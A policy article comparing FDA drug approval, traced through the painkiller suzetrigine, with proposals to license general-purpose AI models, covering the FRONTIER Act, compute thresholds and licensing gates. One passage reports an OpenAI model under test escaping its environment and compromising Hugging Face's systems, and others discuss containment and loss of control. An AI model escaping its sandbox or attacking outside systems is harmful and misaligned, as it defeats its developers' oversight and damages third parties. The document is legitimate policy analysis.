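# Pre-market licensing for general-purpose AI models

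## Drug approval and the proposal to copy it for AI

Under pre-market licensing, a company may not release a product until a public authority has approved it. Governments apply such rules to new medicines, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors. Since the late 2010s, lawyers, scientists, senators and AI executives have proposed extending them to artificial intelligence, especially general-purpose models. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task, including ones their developers did not plan for. Under these proposals, a developer would test its model, send the results to a regulator and wait for permission before release.

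Most people who propose pre-market licensing for AI cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the precedent. The FDA judges a drug for a stated condition, in stated patients, by an outcome fixed before the trial starts. A general-purpose model comes with none of these, so how much of the precedent carries over depends on how much drug approval relies on them. Following one drug through the process is the easiest way to see this.

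### One drug, from laboratory to label

Suzetrigine is a painkiller that Vertex Pharmaceuticals sells as Journavx. The FDA approved it on 30 January 2025 as the first of a new class of non-opioid pain medicines. It blocks Nav1.8, a channel that helps pain-sensing nerves fire by letting sodium in, so it weakens the pain signal before it reaches the brain.

Bravo, Ajala and colleagues (2026) review the first tests, in cells and animals, in *From ion channel biology to clinical practice*. In laboratory tests the drug was more than 31,000 times as selective for Nav1.8 as for any related channel, which matters because a related channel, Nav1.5, works in the heart. In mice with an injured sciatic nerve, the drug reduced sensitivity to touch within 30 minutes, but the effect was gone by 60. Rats taken off it abruptly after 30 days had none of the weight and temperature changes seen in rats taken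 off morphine. However, blocking the mouse channel took roughly 500 times the concentration that blocked the human one, so researchers used models of the human channel to help choose the human dose.

The FDA's first chance to stop a drug comes years before the drug goes on sale. Before giving a drug to people, a developer must file an Investigational New Drug application with animal data, manufacturing information and study plans. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for developers, a review team that includes a physician, a statistician and a pharmacologist then has 30 days to let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, for example because volunteers would face unreasonable risk. Holds are rare, and more often the agency sends comments meant to improve the study.

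Human trials run in three phases. Phase I, in 20 to 100 people, looks for tolerable doses and acute side effects. Phase II gives the drug to up to several hundred patients with the condition, for early evidence of benefit and more evidence on safety. Phase III, in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, tests whether the drug helps a specific population. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs pass Phase I, a third of those pass Phase II, and 25 to 30% of the remainder pass Phase III. These rates imply that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases.

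According to the review *Beyond Opioids*, researchers in suzetrigine's Phase II trials tried several doses on patients recovering from surgery, and only the highest beat placebo. Vertex took that dose into Phase III.

The FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots* set out the two trials that decided the matter. One enrolled 1,118 patients after an abdominoplasty (a "tummy tuck"), the other 1,073 after bunion surgery, all with pain of at least 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers assigned them at random to suzetrigine, a placebo or a standard opioid combination for 48 hours, and neither patients nor staff knew who was taking what. The endpoint, meaning the outcome fixed in advance that settles whether a trial has succeeded, was a sum of pain differences over the 48 hours, SPID48 for short:

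SPID48 = Σ (pain at the start − pain at this rating) × (hours since the previous rating)

A patient whose pain stayed one point below its starting level for two days would score 48. After abdominoplasty, the average score was 118.4 on suzetrigine and 70.1 on placebo, a difference of about one point of pain over the two days. After bunion surgery, the scores were 99.9 and 70.6, a difference of about 0.6 of a point. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance; the probability is very low in both cases. Suzetrigine did slightly better than the opioid in the first trial (the opioid scored 111.8) and clearly worse in the second (120.1). The second result did not prevent approval, because the primary endpoint compared suzetrigine only with placebo. A third trial, which had no comparison group, followed 256 patients for up to 14 days to collect evidence on safety.

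A company with results like these files a new drug application, which must contain reports on all studies, data and analyses, including any from abroad, along with the proposed label. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review, and its reviewers then have 6 to 10 months to reach a decision. Each specialist reviews one part, and inspectors visit the factory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, the reviewers consider whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the manufacturing is sound. They then either approve the drug or send a "complete response letter" explaining why they will not approve the application as it stands.

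Doctors learn what the FDA decided from the drug's label. Suzetrigine's indication, the condition and group of patients for which the FDA approved it, is moderate to severe acute pain in adults. Much of the rest of Vertex's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the label text of January 2025, describes the limits of the evidence. Nobody had studied the drug in acute pain beyond 14 days, and the only pregnancy data came from rats and rabbits. Patients with severe liver disease should avoid the drug, and patients on certain medicines that slow its breakdown must not take it.

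After approval, a drug enters Phase IV, which involves studies in several thousand patients, and the manufacturer must continue to report side effects. The FDA can ask for label changes or take the drug off the market.

### What the indication, the population and the endpoint do

The indication determines what a trial tests. Before the approval, Vertex had also tried suzetrigine on sciatica, a nerve pain that runs from the back into the leg. Pain fell by 2.02 points on the drug and by 1.98 on placebo, as pharmaphorum reported in *Vertex weakens after neuropathic pain trial reads out*. The same molecule, measured on the same 0-to-10 scale, showed a benefit for one condition and practically none for another. A doctor may still prescribe it for sciatica off-label, meaning for a purpose or group that the approval does not cover, but Vertex cannot add sciatica to the label without going back to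 the agency. Even small changes to the indication require a new application. The FDA's *Supplement Approval* letter of 23 January 2026 shows that Vertex had to apply for permission to add postoperative pain to the wording, although both deciding trials had enrolled only surgical patients.

The same sciatica trial shows how much a trial's success depends on its endpoint. The trial met its primary endpoint, but Fierce Biotech's *Vertex's pain trial hits endpoint but sinks stock* explains that this endpoint compared patients' pain with their own pain at the start, not with placebo. If the surgical trials had used that endpoint, the placebo would have met it too.

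Drug approval is loosest about whether the patients tested represent those who will take the drug. Of the 2,447 patients in suzetrigine's three trials, 89% were women and only 129 were 65 or older, and the FDA concluded that it could not tell whether the drug worked differently by sex or age. That gap may matter. Bravo and colleagues cite a rat study in which females reached twelve times the peak blood concentration of males, and they want trials to examine whether men need higher doses. The FDA nonetheless approved the drug for all adults with moderate to severe acute pain, on evidence from patients recovering from two types of operation. Drug regulators therefore do extrapolate, but in this case from one sort of acute pain to another, in the same species, and a prescriber decides whether each patient gets the drug.

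### Approval regulation and what it needs

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call the core of this system "approval regulation". Under their definition, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. Many rules include only one of these two parts. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of certain models to report test results to the government, but gave officials no power to block a release based on those results.

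Testing and the regulator's veto are more valuable together than separately. A regulator with a veto can dictate how firms test, because a firm that ignores the prescribed method will not get approval. The regulator also has its own reason to check the work, since it cannot decide without reliable results. Its bar for launch is usually higher than the firm's own, so the firm runs more experiments than it otherwise would, and these experiments, rather than the official decision, are the system's main cost. Drug companies also have reason to protect their reputation with the regulator. They earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because of patents, so even a very profitable company expects to face the same reviewers again soon. Testing, in turn, gives the regulator grounds for telling good products from bad ones, which makes the veto more than a barrier to entry.

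Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that let this work for medicines:

1. An identifiable product. The unit of regulation is the molecule, and the law defines categories for it, so it is clear which product a set of results belongs to.
2. Identifiable firms. Trials are expensive and a patent needs an owner, so regulators generally know who is developing what.
3. Measurable risks. An endless number of things could go wrong with a drug, but in practice regulators know most of the places to look, the liver for instance, and harms turn up often enough in trials for statistics to work.
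4. Observable testing. A firm has to register a drug before studying it in people, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians all see something of the trials.
5. Observable development. It is hard to sell a secret medicine when insurers pay only for listed products from recognised providers.
6. A supportive industry structure, with few enough firms to keep track of, and professions such as medicine that police how people use the product.

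The list comes from a single industry, so it shows what accompanied approval regulation there but cannot show that every item is necessary. Carpenter and Ezell say they have no proof of the sixth, only reason to suspect that the system depends in part on having a small number of large firms. Even medicines do not fully meet the conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to.

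Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI meets the conditions yet. They see the greatest obstacles as enforcing the rules on testing and release, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they caution against reading this as an "impossibility result", because policy or changes in the industry could bring the conditions about. They cite the FDA's history as evidence. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect and remove drugs already on the market, but not block them beforehand. Pre-market review came in the 1930s and the requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, and in between, pharmacology and statistics had to mature enough to supply the tests. They also admit that this patient view has a weakness, because the worst harms from AI might come before the learning is done and be hard to undo.

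### What a general-purpose model is and how it reaches people

A general-purpose model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values called parameters or weights. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, and often images and computer code, through the network, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the model predicts the material well. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller scale, that uses selected examples or feedback. It can turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. The developer never has to decide what the model is for, in the way that suzetrigine is for acute pain. Models at or near the highest capability yet reached are called frontier models.

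People can use a model in one of two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, add filters, change the model or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

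Under either arrangement, the model is often only one part of what the user interacts with. Unlike pharmacists, who dispense a drug without altering its molecule, other companies write standing instructions for the model, connect it to search engines and private files, and give it tools to run code or operate other software. Engineers call this surrounding software scaffolding. Carpenter and Ezell note that both fine-tuning and scaffolding can change how risky a system is, and that the company deploying a model is often not the one that built it and has less expertise and less access to information about it.

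### The proposal, from 2017 to May 2026

The best-known early version of the proposal is "An FDA for Algorithms", a 2017 article by the lawyer Andrew Tutt. Tutt argued that criminal law and lawsuits after the fact would not be adequate for the harms of complex algorithms, and proposed a federal agency that would have to approve certain classes of algorithms before they could be sold. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures were in place against harmful misuse. This is close to the FDA's own test, which also depends on intended use. Such a test was easier to require in 2017, when most commercial AI systems did one job.

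Congress took up the idea after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke those licences. At the same hearing Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the industry, called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for legislation under which an independent body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to test their models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents.

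By this point, people were using "licensing" to mean several things. Altman and the two senators mainly meant permission to be in the business, which is closer to a banking licence than to drug approval, while Marcus meant permission to release a product. Others wanted licences for training models or for running large data centres. Libertarian writers opposed the whole idea from the start. In a 2024 survey of the debate, Carpenter and Ezell complained that the comparison with the FDA had mostly relied on "vague metaphors".

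President Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term. Federal interest in oversight returned in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the developer Anthropic, alarmed officials. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* described talks on a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models before federal, state and local governments used them, and noted that many of the ideas under discussion had been in the order Trump revoked.

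On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order under which future models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) and Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) both reported the remark. According to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), Trump signed an order on 2 June after postponing an earlier one for fear that it would weaken America's edge. Members of Congress have since proposed their own bills.

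Hassett's version would require more than the FDA does. The agency found suzetrigine safe and effective enough for acute pain in adults, at one dose, with a list of people who should not take it, rather than "proven safe" without qualification. To apply the same standard to a general-purpose model, a regulator would first have to specify an equivalent of "acute pain in adults".

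## What the licence would cover

A regulator has to decide what it is approving before it can specify an approved use, the AI equivalent of "acute pain in adults". A drug regulator approves a molecule, which stays the same after approval. A general-purpose model can change within days, because its developer can fine-tune it and a customer can connect it to a payment system or a store of private code. A successor may replace it within months. Anthropic took its Opus line from version 4.5 to version 5.5 in about a year. A licensing law therefore has to set out what is licensed, which models are included, and when the developer must stop and wait for permission.

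### Developer, model, version or use

A licence for the developer would work like a banking licence, which is roughly what Sam Altman and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023. The regulator would examine how the company protects its weights, how it tests its models, and who inside it can stop a release. The licence would remain valid however many times the developer updated its models, but it would require a great deal of supervision. Carpenter and Ezell note that US bank regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter, and that government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022. Nobody has comparable information about AI developers, many of whom hesitate to share details of their models.

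Even with that information, the regulator would not be judging any particular model, and a well-run company can still release a dangerous one. A developer licence also would not cover firms that build products on someone else's model, which may set their own safety filters and decide how closely to monitor users. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators may want to approve those decisions as well as, or instead of, the original developer's.

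Licensing the model comes closest to drug approval. The regulator would examine what one trained set of weights can do and how it behaves, then approve or refuse it. It would be difficult to decide when a model has stopped being the approved one, since fine-tuning changes the weights and scaffolding changes what the same weights can do. Conversely, Carpenter and Ezell note that a new model trained with nearly the same architecture and data as an approved one might not count as new for regulatory purposes.

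It also matters after approval whether people are using the same product. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If a hundred companies have each fine-tuned a model and given it different tools, their incident reports are much harder to combine, and a regulator cannot easily tell whether a failure in one product affects the others. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because users can train away a model's refusals on their own machines, so the regulator's approval may apply to a model that many people no longer run. Researchers are working on ways to make models harder to modify harmfully, but Carpenter and Ezell consider it an open question how much these will help.

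Licensing each version would close much of this gap for hosted models, because the developer controls every change and could submit it for review. The regulator would test the new version against the old one and concentrate on what had changed. But someone would have to define what counts as a new version. If only new weights count, a developer could add powerful tools without review, but if any change to the product counts, the developer would have to apply whenever it reworded the model's standing instructions. For open-weight models, most of the people making new versions would never apply.

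The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how hard it is to draft something in between. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since produced a revised version. The July text would not license models, but it would require a developer to publish a report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or one with a "substantial modification". A licensing law would need a similar term. The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that "necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk", and gives as examples releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model.

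The definition is close to circular, since the changes that call for a risk assessment are the ones that make one necessary. It also concerns how the developer offers the model, so it is unclear whether retraining the weights behind an unchanged product would count. The bill leaves the detailed criteria to regulations that officials would have to write within 180 days. Large developers would meanwhile describe their own process for deciding what counts.

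A licence for each use would most resemble a drug's indication. A company might apply to use a model for summarising hospital records, and the regulator could then ask who the users are, what the summaries are for, and how often they leave out something important. As Carpenter and Ezell mention, the EU's AI Act already does something similar by requiring developers to assess high-risk systems against standards before deployment. Licensing by use would miss everything people do without declaring a purpose, which includes most of what they do with a chatbot. It would also miss malicious uses such as writing malware, because nobody would apply for a licence for them. When a drug is prescribed off-label, a doctor still decides whether it suits the patient, but a chatbot user normally has no equivalent safeguard.

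Whether to license the task, the model or the company probably depends on the harm. A bad summary of a patient's record is a failure at one task, and a medical regulator can examine that task. Help with hacking or weapons is dangerous whatever product it comes through, so it is more natural to license the model and review any significant changes to it. Security against theft depends on the company. A law that covered all three harms would need more than one kind of licence, but proposals for "licensing AI" rarely distinguish between them.

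### Which models would count

Nobody seriously proposes licensing every neural network, so the law needs a test for what it covers, preferably one that developers can apply to themselves. The FRONTIER Act uses two tests, one based on computing power and the other on money.

The bill defines a "foundation model" as one that a developer has trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The printed bill has a multiplication sign where the exponent should be, so its literal threshold is 260 operations, which would cover practically every model ever trained. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning,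 reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can count it without testing the model and can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders also have some chance of checking it. Carpenter and Ezell note that very large training runs take place in large data centres, whose owners may notice a run that a developer has not reported.

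The bill then sorts developers by size, counting their affiliates and looking back over 36 months:

| Category | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum |
| Large frontier developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

A company falls into one of these categories only if it has trained a frontier model or started to train one. Duties increase with size, and only very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside body for continuing assessments. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes cosponsor Representative Scott Franklin's reasoning that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

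Revenue is easy to check, and using it spares small firms the paperwork, but a regulator can learn very little about a model from it. The bill also counts a developer as "very large" only if it passes both financial tests, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI in three years and earned $4 billion would not qualify. One that had spent the same and sold nothing would have only the basic duties, however capable its model. This is plausible because an AI laboratory can raise billions from investors long before it has customers.

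A more basic problem with the compute threshold is that most of the Claude models Anthropic, a leading developer, released in 2026 would not have been frontier models under the FRONTIER Act's definition. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of these models used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the remark that "in many cases they used considerably less", and adds that, according to a clarification from Anthropic, the figure includes the training that follows the main run. The Act would count the same things.

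The threshold may still have caught Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" leaves room for those two to have exceeded it. Even so, the threshold is too high, because it is supposed to mark the frontier and several frontier models fall below it.

It will get worse with time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, which means that each year developers need about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability. Suppose some dangerous capability takes exactly 10^26 operations today. After t years it takes

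C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A capability that now takes ten times the threshold would drop below it in about 15 months. The sixfold rate is an estimate, but a slower one only postpones the result. At threefold a year, the same capability would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, about a ninth of the threshold.

Under the July text, the official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce, may "by regulation increase" the thresholds but cannot reduce them, although reducing them would be an obvious remedy. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must "determine whether an increase is warranted", considering advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. By the first review, on the sixfold estimate, the capability in the example would take one thirty-sixth of the compute on which the threshold is based.

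As chips get cheaper and more companies cross 10^26 operations, a regulator with a small staff may prefer to raise the threshold and spend its time on the few best models. That would be a reason based on which models are the most advanced in a given year, not on how safe they are. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 will, if anything, be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2026, so efficiency gains are no reason to think it safer. Lowering the threshold to 2.8 × 10^24 has a drawback too, because the law would also cover developers who used that much compute inefficiently and produced unremarkable models.

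The compute count leaves out some sources of capability. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the definition does not clearly add the large model's compute to the small model's total. The drafters evidently knew about this, because elsewhere in the bill an emergency order against one model would extend by default to later models trained "in substantial part" on its outputs, but the definition of a frontier model has no matching clause. Scaffolding can also make a model much more capable without adding to the total.

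A threshold based on measured capability avoids these problems because it covers a model for what it can do, however little it cost to develop. For instance, the law might cover any model that can complete a specified hacking exercise. The drawback is that somebody has to test the model to learn whether the law applies. A developer cannot be sure of the result before training, and one that would rather not be covered has a reason not to test thoroughly.

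Pretraining loss might offer an earlier signal. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would hold back at a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures and agrees that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. For a licensing law, the main drawback is probably that models learn much of their skill at coding and science problems during reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a lot in how well they hack.

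The remaining option is to define coverage by rank, such as the ten best models or every model within some distance of the best one on an agreed index. Coverage would then follow the frontier without anyone revising a number, and the regulator's workload would stay about the same. But a model that could help someone make a weapon in January could still do so in December, after it has fallen to fifteenth place and left the scheme. Rank would therefore suit a government that mainly wants to see new abilities early, perhaps to give defenders time to prepare, much better than one that wants to keep a specific ability out of circulation.

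Compute therefore seems a better reason to test a model than to license it. A law could set a fairly low compute threshold, which officials could raise or lower, and require every developer above it to run a short set of capability tests. The results would decide which models needed approval, so the threshold would no longer have to serve as a proxy for danger. Developers of unremarkable models would still have to pay for the tests, and a dangerous model trained with little compute could still fall below the threshold.

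### Where the gate would sit

The earliest stage at which a regulator could require a licence is before training. Carpenter and Ezell raise this possibility because developing a model carries its own risks. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product, whereas a failed drug is unlikely to be stolen. They say approval might be needed for large training runs, certain later modifications and the operation of large data centres.

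If a licence is required before training, the regulator has no model to test. It could examine the company's security, its plans for testing, and a forecast of how capable the model will be. It could stop a reckless project before there was a model to steal, but for most projects its decision would rest on a guess. Efficiency gains also make the requirement harder to enforce, because smaller training runs are easier to hide. backslashN has the same worry about international agreements that rely on monitoring big computing clusters, and suspects that unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already.

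A second possible gate comes before the developer's own staff use the model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill of this type, the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal or external deployment. The main argument for this gate is that developers use their models to build the next ones. Kaplan argues that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems improve their own successors with nobody in control. This could happen before any public release.

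The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use, but without requiring prior approval. It would require large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally and to send the Commerce Department summaries of the risks, normally every three months. An approval requirement would need a clear boundary between testing a model and using it, which is hard to draw in a company whose engineers try out unfinished versions on their own work. A strict rule could leave them waiting for permission at every stage.

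Most people picture a licence being required before public release. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval at this point. By then the model is finished, its safeguards are in place, and the regulator can test what customers will get. A public release is also very hard to hide. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" could be used to specify which releases need approval. It covers making a model available "to a third party for use, modification, copying ...", and it excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". Under that definition, the developer could use the model internally and give outside testers access before getting approval.

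In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test got out of its test environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The damage came from the testing and did not depend on a public release. A regulator that licensed only the release of models would have had no decision to make at that stage, and might have been waiting for the test results.

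Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state's law, SB 53, did not apply to the OpenAI case, and that State Senator Scott Wiener considers this a mistake. In Congress, Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by pushing to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

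Nothing in the July text's list of requirements specifically concerns keeping a model under test inside its environment. Developers would have to report a loss of control over a frontier model, including during internal use, within 72 hours, but a report comes after the event. Large developers would have to explain how they protect their weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, which is mainly a defence against intruders. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend even internal work, but only over an imminent risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one company could easily fall short of that threshold.

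Requiring a licence before internal use would not necessarily have helped, because developers normally test a model before deciding to use it. If the law counted testing as internal use, developers would need approval before they could run the tests on which approval depends. The FDA avoids this problem with the Investigational New Drug application, through which it allows a trial to begin long before it decides whether to approve the drug. An AI regulator could likewise allow tests of dangerous abilities after reviewing how the developer will isolate the model, who will monitor it and how they will shut it down, then decide on release once it has the results.

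## Turning open-ended use into claims that can be tested

A regulator can use test results only if it has a specific question to settle. For the painkiller suzetrigine, the question was whether patients recovering from surgery had less pain over 48 hours than patients on placebo. Critics of licensing say nobody can write such a question for a general-purpose model, because it has no defined use like a drug's indication.

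*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a response to Kevin Hassett's remark about drug-style approval, contrasts AI models with "pills designed and tested for a specific use". Because models have countless safe uses and some dangerous ones, the essay raises the questions of what "safety" would mean, who would define it and how long proving it would take. The essay comes from longtime opponents of AI licensing, but advocates of much stricter rules see the same difficulty. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the FDA's approach carries over best to finished applications. It warns of "potentially intractable challenges" in applying that approach to the underlying models, such as identifying every possible harm in advance. The FDA has a similar worry about medical devices that use generative AI. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for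 regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency's view that the range of inputs and outputs may be "too large for such testing to be practical".

Writing the decision out as a sum shows why more testing does not remove the difficulty. To find out whether releasing a model would do more good than harm, a regulator would need

N = Σ p(u) × (b(u) − h(u))

Here u stands for a use, p(u) for how often people put the model to that use, and b(u) and h(u) for the average benefit and harm when they do. For a drug with one indication, the sum has one term, and a trial estimates it. For a general-purpose model, nobody can list the uses, and nobody knows how common each one is until people have the model. A regulator that had tested a thousand uses still could not tell how much of the sum it had covered. Some harms may also be unforeseen. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of bank stress tests before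 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The objection holds against a licence that declares a model safe and beneficial in general. But the FDA does not approve drugs as safe and beneficial in general either, and doctors use them in many ways that nobody tested.

### Who restrains off-label use

Off-label prescribing is legal and common. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of American office-based doctors' prescribing of common drugs was off-label, and that most of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. A defender of licensing could therefore argue that a regulator need only test and approve a model for one purpose, and can tolerate its other uses.

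However, several parties can limit off-label drug use. Manufacturers generally may not promote uses the label does not cover. Doctors know the patient's history and other medicines, and can be sued or lose their licences for prescribing recklessly. A pharmacist may query the dose, and an insurer may refuse to pay. The AI Now Institute calls doctors and insurers a "second line of defense" for cases where the FDA's review was not rigorous enough. Carpenter and Ezell add the courts, and note that the equivalent institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

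Someone who asks a chatbot whether to double a dose gets an answer without anyone examining them first. The company has no reason to discourage the question, since it sells the model as generally useful. The closest equivalent to a prescriber may be an employer that decides which tasks its staff can use a model for, but an employer doesn't review each case, and most private users have nobody in that role. A model's own refusals are not an independent check either, because they are part of the product the regulator is supposed to test.

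Approving one use and tolerating the others would therefore leave most of what people do with a model unrestricted. A workable licence needs either a claim that holds whatever the user wants or some limit on use. People have suggested at least five ways to provide such a claim or limit. We can compare them using an invented model called Alder, which answers questions, writes code and browses the web. Its developer hosts it and expects 50 million users.

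### Test only for severe hazards

A regulator could assess only a few of the worst terms in the sum. It would list a few disasters, such as help with biological weapons, help with major cyberattacks, and a model escaping its developer's control. Alder could go on sale if tests showed that it was not capable enough to contribute much to any of them, or that its safeguards held those capabilities back. The regulator would make no finding about benefit. It would also not need to know how common each use was, because hazards of this size matter even if only one user in ten million pursues them.

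American drug law worked roughly this way from 1938 until 1962, when it began to require evidence of effectiveness. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an AI approval process modelled on aircraft certification, describes the disaster that prompted the 1938 law. In 1937 the maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid antibacterial medicine, checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people.

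Without a finding of benefit, a regulator has no principled way to accept a risk. The FDA approves toxic cancer drugs because untreated cancer is worse. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them, and a regulator that ignores the repairs can only set an absolute limit. Such a limit is easier to defend for biological weapons, where few legitimate users need the dangerous help, than for hacking, where many do. The AI Now Institute argues that regulators should therefore assess safety and efficacy together. Even critics of an FDA for AI ask for much the same, since they want any safety evaluation to count the diagnoses and discoveries that a delay would hold up.

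The list can also be wrong, as the elixir's maker showed. Carpenter and Ezell mention what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the "Lucretius problem", the assumption that the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen. A regulator can add a hazard to the list after discovering it, but by then many people may already be using a model that has it.

This route leaves out ordinary harm entirely. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for their mental health. Alder could pass every test for weapons and hacking and give terrible advice to someone who is suicidal. For a licence on the model itself, this route is still the most direct answer to the missing-indication objection, provided nobody mistakes the licence for a general certificate of safety.

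### Approve each high-stakes use

The United States and the European Union already classify software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation defines that purpose by what the maker states in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. A general-purpose chatbot sold without medical claims therefore usually falls outside the device rules, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

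In a 2023 *Nature Medicine* article, "Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices", Stephen Gilbert and colleagues argued that a chatbot that gives patients diagnostic or treatment advice functions as a medical device and should need approval as one. They thought the chatbots of the time could not be approved because their answers were too unreliable and their nearly endless range of inputs and outputs made them very hard to validate. They did not rule out approval for products with tighter controls.

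Regulators have since moved towards approving such narrower products, but not towards covering general chatbots. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI in November 2024 and again in 2025. At the 2024 meeting, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, FDA scientist Aldo Badano said the main scientific challenges included the difficulty of defining an intended use for open-ended products and the fact that the underlying model often comes from a different company. At the 2025 meeting, experts worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for mental health support, and one said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The FDA noted in a background paper that devices may rely on models "that may not themselves be medical devices".

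In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to evaluate devices of this kind. Testing would cover "the final user-facing device" rather than the general-purpose model on its own. A model's developer could file confidential information about training data, known failures and planned updates for device makers to refer to, but the filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

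The FDA's discussion paper also suggests a way to decide which uses are high-stakes. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes a grid that ranks uses by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the software only gives information. The FDA would judge realistic whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling a patient what to do.

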